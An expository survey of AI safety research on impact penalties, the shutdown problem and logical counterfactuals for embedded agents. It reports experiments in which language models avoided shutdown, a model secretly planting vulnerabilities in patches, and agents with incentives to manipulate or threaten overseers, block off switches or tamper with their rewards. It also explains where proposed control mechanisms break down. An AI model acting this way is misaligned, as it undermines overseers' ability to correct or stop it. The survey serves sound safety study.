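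A simplified scoring shows how the baselines differ. Suppose there are 20 steps, and anything left on the belt reaches the end at step 5. The agent earns 50 points for its task. After lifting the vase off the belt at step 1, the agent can leave it off or put it back, in which case the vase breaks at step 7. Under the first two baselines, the agent loses a point for every step at which the state of the vase (broken or whole) or the sushi (eaten or not) differs from the baseline. Under stepwise inaction, it loses a point for each action that changes what would eventually happen to the vase or the sushi if the agent then stopped.

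| Baseline | Vase: lift off and leave | Vase: lift off, then put back | Sushi: leave alone | Sushi: take off the belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 36 | 34 | 50 |
| Inaction | 34 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Stepwise inaction | 49 | 48 | 50 | 49 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent does best by taking away the diner's food, because the dish was uneaten when the agent began. This is called interference. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. This is called offsetting. Stepwise inaction gives the desired behavior in both cases.

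Stepwise inaction needs a forecast to detect delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on the belt. The penalty therefore has to compare two predicted futures, called inaction rollouts: one where the agent takes the action and then stops, and one where it stops immediately.

### Two ways to measure a difference

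A simple deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It treats all irreversible changes alike, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, asks how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a discount of at most 1. When γ = 1, this is just the agent's best chance of ever getting from x to y. If s is the current state and b the baseline, the penalty is

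d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

where the sum runs over all n possible states y.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

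r(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If a goal is worth 10 to an idle agent and 4 after it smashes some equipment, the smashing adds 6 to the top of the fraction. The designers don't know the correct goal, but they hope that whatever makes many random goals harder to achieve would also make the correct one harder to achieve. Gains count as well as losses, so an action that raises the value from 10 to 16 also adds 6. Counting gains discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, which would make almost every goal easier to achieve.

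The simple formula can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With a discount of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting is worth 249 because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Inaction rollouts also fix this problem.

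### Gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with every combination of baseline and measure, and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the desired one. On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. On the vase belt, most penalties with the inaction baseline led to offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability was an exception, because lifting a vase is reversible and so the agent receives no penalty to offset. Stepwise inaction with either relative reachability or attainable utility did well on both belts and in a room where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

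The agents had two advantages that real ones would lack. They used a perfect model to predict the results of inaction. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty using a hidden score that represented the designer's true preferences, and a designer who had such a score would hardly need a penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals, changing one design choice at a time. The version with stepwise inaction and rollouts passed all five tests. The version that compared outcomes with the starting state interfered with a pallet on its way to a person, and the version that compared them with never having acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off switch. As few as five random goals could be enough, which supports the idea that very different goals depend on the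 same things.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration. They scored side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed naturally.

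The choice of baseline also mattered outside the toy rooms. In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of a standard learning algorithm and caused 39% of the side effects. It caused three quarters of the side effects in a second task and 63% in a third, where it also earned less reward than the standard algorithm. A cruder method, which penalised any change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in those two tasks, where little moved by itself, but usually earned no reward in the task with random growth.

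### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. They replace the values Qᵢ with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models that review a proposed action. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σ|qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the main AI's own rating, qᵢ is an overseer's score, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each choice, someone reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate of harm and η the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless choices cancel one harmful one.

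This addresses the old problem of choosing the penalty's weight, and it comes with a guarantee. After T choices, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the extra term after 300 choices is 3.7 percentage points. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks. It does require that the baseline action never cause any loss, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline, and that someone measure the losses.

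In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it was secretly instructed to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Vulnerable patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
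| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to most of its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Ignoring them and choosing the thorough patch on a random 9% of problems would also have resulted in about 5% vulnerable patches, and would have solved about 13.5% of the problems. The method did better in a text adventure game, where a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

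Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline action, with a target of 10%, and got rates between 9.8% and 11.1%. This suggests that the rate stays near the target mainly because of the feedback. But the researchers knew which patches had planted vulnerabilities. Side-effect penalties were supposed to cover harms that nobody had thought of, whereas this method needs someone to recognize each harm afterwards. Overman and Bayati also note that the method doesn't suit rare catastrophes. A single disaster in 300 choices is a rate of only 0.3%, far below the 10% target.

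Their method does not require a model of the world without the AI, because the overseers compare two proposed actions. Other recent work penalizes specified harms directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favors that can damage an absent team's work. A penalty reduced the harm rate on favors designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favors, down from 77.5%.

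### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

An AI driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that inaction is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline always includes a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

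Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats it as whatever happens by default, good or bad, and uses it only to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. The highway example is a decisive objection to the first use. It is less damaging to the second, although the coffee shows that attribution can go wrong as well. (For a program that can prove what it will do, even the supposition that it does nothing is hard to interpret.)

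*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative by Vanessa Kosoy, which compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. This comparison would work for the car if a human could do the job and the AI could predict how well the human would do it.

Offsetting makes it harder still to find one baseline for every task. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot should close the door, but if it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, it should not undo the rescue. The inaction baseline encourages the robot to undo both actions. Stepwise inaction doesn't encourage it to undo either, because the robot receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

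Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to separate the two cases. The unbroken vase on the belt is a consequence of completing the task, so the agent should leave it alone. The open door is only a means to the task, so the agent may reverse it. This seems right for tasks with a clear end point, but someone has to supply the graph and mark the goal in it. They leave open how to handle other kinds of task.

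### Effects that pass through other people

An AI that is penalised for everything that would not have happened if it had done nothing is also penalised for other people's reactions to its actions. If the AI moves a vase and someone reacts by breaking the vase, the breakage counts against the AI. The AI therefore has a reason to stop people from doing things, a problem known as clinginess.

Alexander Turner tried to separate the AI's effects from everyone else's. In one version, he imagines that the AI does nothing while the person behaves as though they had seen it act. He attributes the effects that disappear to the AI and the rest to the person. This works if the person could have broken the vase anyway. If the vase was out of reach until the AI moved it, the person can't break it in the imagined case, so the AI is blamed for the breakage again. Turner's final version repeats the comparison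 at every step and counts only effects that occur in the real outcome. Under his assumptions, this version no longer penalises the AI for the person's decision.

One of those assumptions is that the designer can identify all the relevant agents. The counterfactual calculation changes the AI's action while holding each person's choices fixed, so it depends on knowing which events are choices and who makes them. In a model made only of physical events, a hand that swings a hammer is another consequence of what the AI did. If the designer overlooks someone, the AI is penalised for what that person does and so has a reason to control them.

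Even if every agent is identified, the AI could threaten or persuade people to do the damage for it, since it incurs no penalty for their actions. Turner doubts that anyone can distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

AUP measures only what the AI itself can achieve, so the AI could also gain power by building a second machine to act on its behalf, as Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency*. A penalty for losing abilities still works, but the AI can get around a penalty for gaining them unless the designer can tell which machines are acting for it.

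### What counts as a change

All these penalties depend on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is whole or broken, and a candle, which can only burn down. If the description records only whether the candle is new or used up, the room has four states. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, and so does burning the candle, so undiscounted relative reachability gives both a penalty of 0.5. If a description of the same room records 100 different candle lengths, the penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5, but the penalty for burning the candle right down rises to 0.99.

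Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps using human feedback. This would help, but the penalty would then depend on the knowledge of human values it was meant to avoid needing. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant's AI is penalised by the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Naiff and Goel retell a more extreme case, in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and displace the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change if measured by the mass displaced.

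For narrow uses, the parties can agree by contract which effects count. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares do(action) with do(nothing) only on items the parties have named, such as financial ledgers and production systems, so damage to anything else doesn't count.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid defining their variables carefully. They could define the Shanghai stock exchange as whatever signal comes down a certain wire, because they wanted to use so many variables that an AI could not take over without disturbing some of them. This may work for quantities tied to physical instruments, but it is less convincing for quantities that exist only in the AI's world model, because the model changes as the AI learns. Naiff and Goel point out that people's ideas of impact change in the same way. For example, someone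 who loses their faith stops regarding private blasphemy as a momentous act.

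## Making an AI indifferent to being switched off

Attainable utility preservation discourages an agent from disabling its off switch as part of a wider penalty. Other researchers have worked on the off switch directly. An AI with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no survival instinct, because it will usually achieve less once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a small formal puzzle, the shutdown problem. They look for a utility function that gives an agent five properties:

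1. It shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Some language models have failed the first requirement in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down ended the resistance, so much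 of it was probably confusion about conflicting instructions. (*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a similar test.) Clearer instructions don't help in the formal puzzle, because the agent there already has complete information about what the button does.

### Compensation for the lost task

Suppose the agent's task is worth 10, shutting down when the button is pressed is worth 1, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 5.5 if it leaves the button alone. If it can block the button by giving up 2 units of task value, it gets 8 for certain, so it blocks the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 makes things worse, because the agent would then press the button itself, or behave badly enough that somebody else did.

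Setting both values to 10 works until circumstances change. An agent that wins the lottery can suddenly achieve much more by staying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, therefore suggested a correction that changes along with the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is U_N, the normal goal, if nobody pressed the button. After a press it is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and

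f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

In the example, the compensation f is 10 − 1 = 9. After the button is pressed, the agent gets 1 for shutting down plus the 9, which equals the 10 it would have got from the task. It still shuts down when told to, because the first action has already fixed the 9 and only the 1 depends on what it does next.

The agent no longer gains by blocking the button. Blocking it would reduce the task's value to 8 and the correction to 7, so the agent would get 8 with or without a press. Blocking would also bring no gain if it reduced the task's value only slightly. Soares and colleagues prove that before the press, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues its normal goal and believes nobody will press the button.

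An agent like that won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines stop after a shutdown command lowers the task's value by 0.1, from 10 to 9.9. If it includes the stop command, shutdown is worth 1 and the correction adds 8.9, for a total of 9.9. If it doesn't, the machines will keep running after a press, which might be worth −100 under U_S, but the correction then adds 110, for a total of 10. The agent therefore leaves out the stop command, because the correction offsets the damage however large it is.

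This looks hard to fix. An agent that behaves exactly like a pure task-maximizer until its shutdown button is pressed can't also spend effort on its own shutdown, so the fourth and fifth requirements conflict unless someone specifies how much effort is enough.

### Conditional and causal corrections

The formula uses the expected value of the task conditional on nobody pressing the button, which gives the agent an incentive to manage the news by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then imply heads, so the conditional value of the task would rise to 10. After tails, the agent would get the same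 10 as compensation, so it would give up almost 5 units of value to build the arm. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* shows a similar flaw in giving the two cases fixed weights. Suppose the agent always gives the pressed case a weight of 25%, and an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent plans to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as though it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

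The causal version of the correction replaces "given that nobody pressed the button" with do(no press). This deletes the arrow from the coin to the button, so the chance of heads stays at one half. The task is then worth 5 with or without the arm, and the agent has no reason to build it. The two versions agree when the press has no connection with anything else that affects the task, but differ when the agent can create such a connection.

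The causal version also has problems. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* builds this version from a rare random event, much as the counterfactual oracle uses erasures. With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism jams the button, and with the same probability it presses the button. The agent gets credit for its task only if the mechanism jams the button, and for shutting down only if the mechanism presses it. Neither the agent nor anyone else can affect the button in those cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere with it. The agent never learns whether the mechanism has acted, so it shuts down after any press in case the mechanism caused it.

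But the agent now plans as if those rare cases were the only ones. Suppose the cases have equal weight and there is a 50% chance that people will push the button. The agent then acts as though there were a 25% chance that people push the button and it stays up. If the mechanism jams one button in a thousand, the true chance is 1 in 2,000, and anyone who knows this can win money from the agent.

The more serious problem is that people who push a jammed button will try something else, such as bombs. The agent gives great weight to the case where the button jams, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not using bombs. People notice and react when a shutdown button fails, whereas the oracle's designers could hide an answer so that nobody reacted to it.

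### Events the agent cannot rig

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines the kind of independence a solution needs. An event is unriggable if its probability, after any history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The event is then causally independent of the agent's conduct, though the agent may still learn whether it happened.

Their example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later serves drinks. It earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 point if it asks for ID. Humans check 1% of visitors, and the robot loses 1 point if they find that it made a mistake. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a visitor is an adult two thirds of the time. Going by appearance would earn the robot about 0.50 points per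 visitor. It gives everyone a wristband instead, because that earns 0.99.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is to reward the robot according to whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. That depends only on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

This approach doesn't let people control the agent in the real world, which is a severe flaw in a shutdown button. The agent would respond to whether people would have pressed the button if it had followed some harmless default policy. If it did something alarming and people rushed to press the button, pressing it would have no effect.

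Their alternative uses rare events, like the jamming mechanism, so it keeps a link to what people actually do. It requires each rare event to be statistically independent of the reward that goes with it. Bombs violate this condition because a jam makes them more likely and they reduce the reward.

### Planning in a world without the button

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, puts the counterfactual into the agent's world model instead of adding a correction to its reward. The agent acts in what he calls the learning world, which may be the real one, but chooses its actions in a planning world, a deliberately inaccurate copy. To make a stop button, the designer builds a planning world in which pressing the button has no effect, so the agent gains nothing there by guarding it. The agent finds the best plan in that world and carries out the first step in reality, where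 separate code stops it if someone has pressed the button.

A second design lets people replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Holtman first shows how an ordinary planner would misuse the terminal. The planner can either make 10 paperclips or spend the time typing in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000 at every step. It would choose to type, and would fight the people guarding the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman then redraws the arrows in the planning world so that the current reward function scores all future steps. Typing in a new function now brings no reward and doesn't change how future steps are scored, so the agent makes paperclips.

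Holtman says this agent behaves identically to his earlier one, which used a balancing term in the reward, but that its safety properties are much easier to see. The design also needs little ontology identification, because the variable it neutralizes is the digital signal from the terminal. The terminal's metal and plastic are still part of the ordinary world model, so the agent might melt them down for paperclips. To discourage this, Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby.

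People are harder to deal with. The agent might find that threatening them makes them help with its paperclips, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. In simulations of the terminal design, the people in the planning world sometimes attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, and this affected the agent's actions in the real world, which is the same problem as with the bombs. Holtman doesn't claim to remove these indirect incentives entirely, and recommends using several safety mechanisms at once, including one that stops the agent if it expects to achieve a suspiciously large amount.

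### Influence that passes through the operator

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this method to anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They call it delicate state. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

E[U(a, Z_d)]

where Z_d is the course the delicate state would have taken if the agent had chosen a default action d. Effects that reach the goal by other causal paths still count.

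In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to collect the 10. The path-specific agent assesses the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short way, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

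The agent can still do harm without an incentive to do it. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They note that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulator.

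An obvious use would be to treat the beliefs of the person at the shutdown button as delicate state. The agent would then have no incentive to deceive that person, but it would also have no incentive to warn them of a fault. Ideally it would inform them without manipulating them, but nobody has a formula for the difference. Soares and colleagues describe one pattern of manipulation, in which an agent gives up some task value to make a button press less likely. They add that honest conduct can fit the same pattern. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make its subagents safe, which might reassure the programmers. Penalizing deception doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside the definition of deception.

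### Removing the preference

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that shows how exact a correction has to be. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by backward induction, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

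*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), so that they have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent prefers three coins to two if both runs last an hour, but has no preference between three coins in an hour and ten coins in a day. If it were indifferent between those two, a tiny bonus to either would make it prefer that one. A lack of preference can survive such a bonus, just as someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after the law firm offers another $50 a year. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent ignores the probabilities of different run lengths when it chooses. It would therefore use no resources to make a shutdown earlier or later.

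This proposal avoids the counterfactual that f requires, because no one has to estimate what the agent would have earned without the press. It still needs a definition of when a run ends. If the agent has left a copy of itself on another computer, someone must decide whether the copy counts as the same agent, which is a question of agent detection.

To train this behavior, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The best policy is then to choose the length at random and do as well as possible within it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger reinforcement learning agents and to language models. In a test unlike their training, the language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened.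 *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to at most 1%. The Qwen model still paid nearly a third of the time, so it was not yet neutral.

Thorstad objects that such agents lose too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, and the gap between the two agents grows without limit as the long run gets more valuable. Cullen and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventional ones, depending on the algorithm. But their measure compares the coins an agent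 collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so both agents in this example get a perfect score. The figures therefore don't measure the loss Thorstad objects to, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

### Giving up a requirement

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements throughout a class of environments where the agent can switch itself off and receive no further reward, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. The theorem applies to agents that value whatever reward they will actually receive, so it is less of a problem for designs like Holtman's, which use the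 current reward function to evaluate the future. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for modifying any goal to meet every requirement except the one about new agents, for which the method needs an extension.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) drops the third requirement and makes shutdown the AI's final goal. If the AI ever escapes human control, it will switch itself off instead of doing harm. Until then, it has an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off, and frightening them might be the quickest way. Goldstein thinks this problem is manageable.

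Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong consider only agents that can't modify themselves, which leaves out the fourth requirement. They ask whether such an agent will learn to avoid interruptions. As Arbital explains, the answer depends on the algorithm. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available next, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, learns from what actually happened, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change fixes this. *The Veto Variable* notes that the guarantee against learning to avoid interruptions holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of long training.

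Another approach gives up indifference and makes the AI care whether its off switch is pressed. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, an AI tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It accepts shutdown because the human's decision is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown in a similar way, and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about other acts. That condition is awkward, since people usually want to switch an AI off because of what it is doing.

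Thorstad defends the general idea with the example of his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when asked. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request is a sign of danger, and an agent that cares about people would take that into account.

For this to work, the agent must already have roughly the right goal, but the button is there in case it doesn't. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It may be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn the answer from them, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them.

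## An agent that can predict its own decision

Every design for a shutdown button assumes an agent that reasons well about the consequences of its actions. MIRI spent years on a more basic proposal, usually called highly reliable agent designs. Its researchers wanted to define good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, precisely enough to give guarantees about a system built that way. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for this work in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. The most modest is that the work will produce some useful results along the way. Two others are that it will clear up confusions that make alignment hopeless, and that it will let someone build a safe agent from the ground up. The most ambitious is that it will let researchers predict what any AI will do, however its developers made it.

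To choose, an agent must compare what would follow from each of its options. But if it knows its own program, it may be able to work out which option it will take. Taking any other option is then as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7000. The question of what would happen if the agent took that other option is a logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed method for answering such questions.

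*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between a guaranteed reward of 1/2 and a second option, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program picks the guaranteed reward and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will pick the guaranteed reward, the second option is worth 1, so it should pick that instead. If it knows it will pick the second option, that option is worth 0, so it should pick the guaranteed reward. No agent can both know everything that follows from its own program and always pick the better option in this problem.

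### The five-and-ten problem

That offer is rigged against the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, nobody is trying to trick it. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and the world as two short programs, A and U, which can each refer to the other's code. U pays 5 if A outputs 5, and 10 if A outputs 10. The agent works like this:

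1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, U pays x, and if A outputs 10, U pays y".
2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5.
3. Otherwise it outputs 10.

This looks safe, because $5 is never more than $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Anyone who trusts the axioms of arithmetic believes that a statement with a proof is true. As an article in Inference explains, Löb showed that the axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that they can prove anyway. Writing □P for "P has a proof", the theorem is

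□(□P → P) → □P

To show that P has a proof, it is therefore enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true.

Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, U pays 5, and if A outputs 10, U pays 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10, so the second half is true as well. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
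5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's axioms can prove this, because steps 2 to 4 only trace what two known programs do.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true, so the agent has no false beliefs. But it wrongly treats "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as information about the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent won't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking time doesn't help, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

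The agent is biased towards the $5 because its code acts only on proofs that favour the $5. A fairer agent would look for short proofs first and act on the first one that shows either option is better. In this simple world, the correct proof is very short, so the agent takes the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the agent would find a spurious proof first.

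### Conditioning on something that will not happen

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero, just as it was for an oracle asked to assume something that its data rule out.

Giving every action a small positive probability avoids division by zero, but the resulting expected values can still be unreasonable. Suppose the agent thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would lose the money. Its expected gain from taking the $10 is then zero, however small the chance of damage. It therefore takes the $5, so it never sees evidence against this belief.

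### Two copies of one program

The choice of counterfactual matters even more when an agent has a copy. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play a prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms and with identical inputs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If each copy treats the other's move as fixed, defecting is always better, because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Pearl's method of intervention gives this answer, because no causal arrow leads from one copy's move to the other's. But the copies always make the same move, so they get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. Their choices are logically dependent despite being causally independent, like the displays of two calculators working out the same sum.

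The programs don't have to be identical. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that costs the other agent $5.

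*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In one example, each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, cares only about the current round, and starts with some credence that its opponent is a copy of itself. It defects until this credence passes 50%. If the credence starts at 20%, it passes 50% once fewer than a quarter of the other programs its opponent might be, weighted by prior probability, would have defected in every round so far. Two such copies start cooperating in the same round and continue from then on.

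These agents treat their own choices as evidence about their opponents. Cheryl reasoned the same way when she gave up bananas because eating them was evidence of a potassium deficiency, even though avoiding them could not cure it. The method therefore needs some way to distinguish cases like hers from cases where the opponent is a copy of the agent.

It also has the earlier problem of dividing zero by zero when an agent becomes certain of its own behavior. Suppose an agent is almost sure that both players will cooperate, and gives the remaining probability ε to both defecting. Conditional on its own defection, the other player defects with probability ε/ε = 1, so the agent expects to get 1 from defecting and keeps cooperating. If it instead gives ε to defecting while the other player cooperates, it expects 3 from defecting and switches. As ε shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs approach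 the same certainty that both players cooperate, so this certainty doesn't determine which counterfactual is right. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this in their definition of objective equilibrium with a "dependency distribution", supplied from outside, that specifies how the players' programs are related. A theory of logical counterfactuals should provide that information.

### Trying other actions at random

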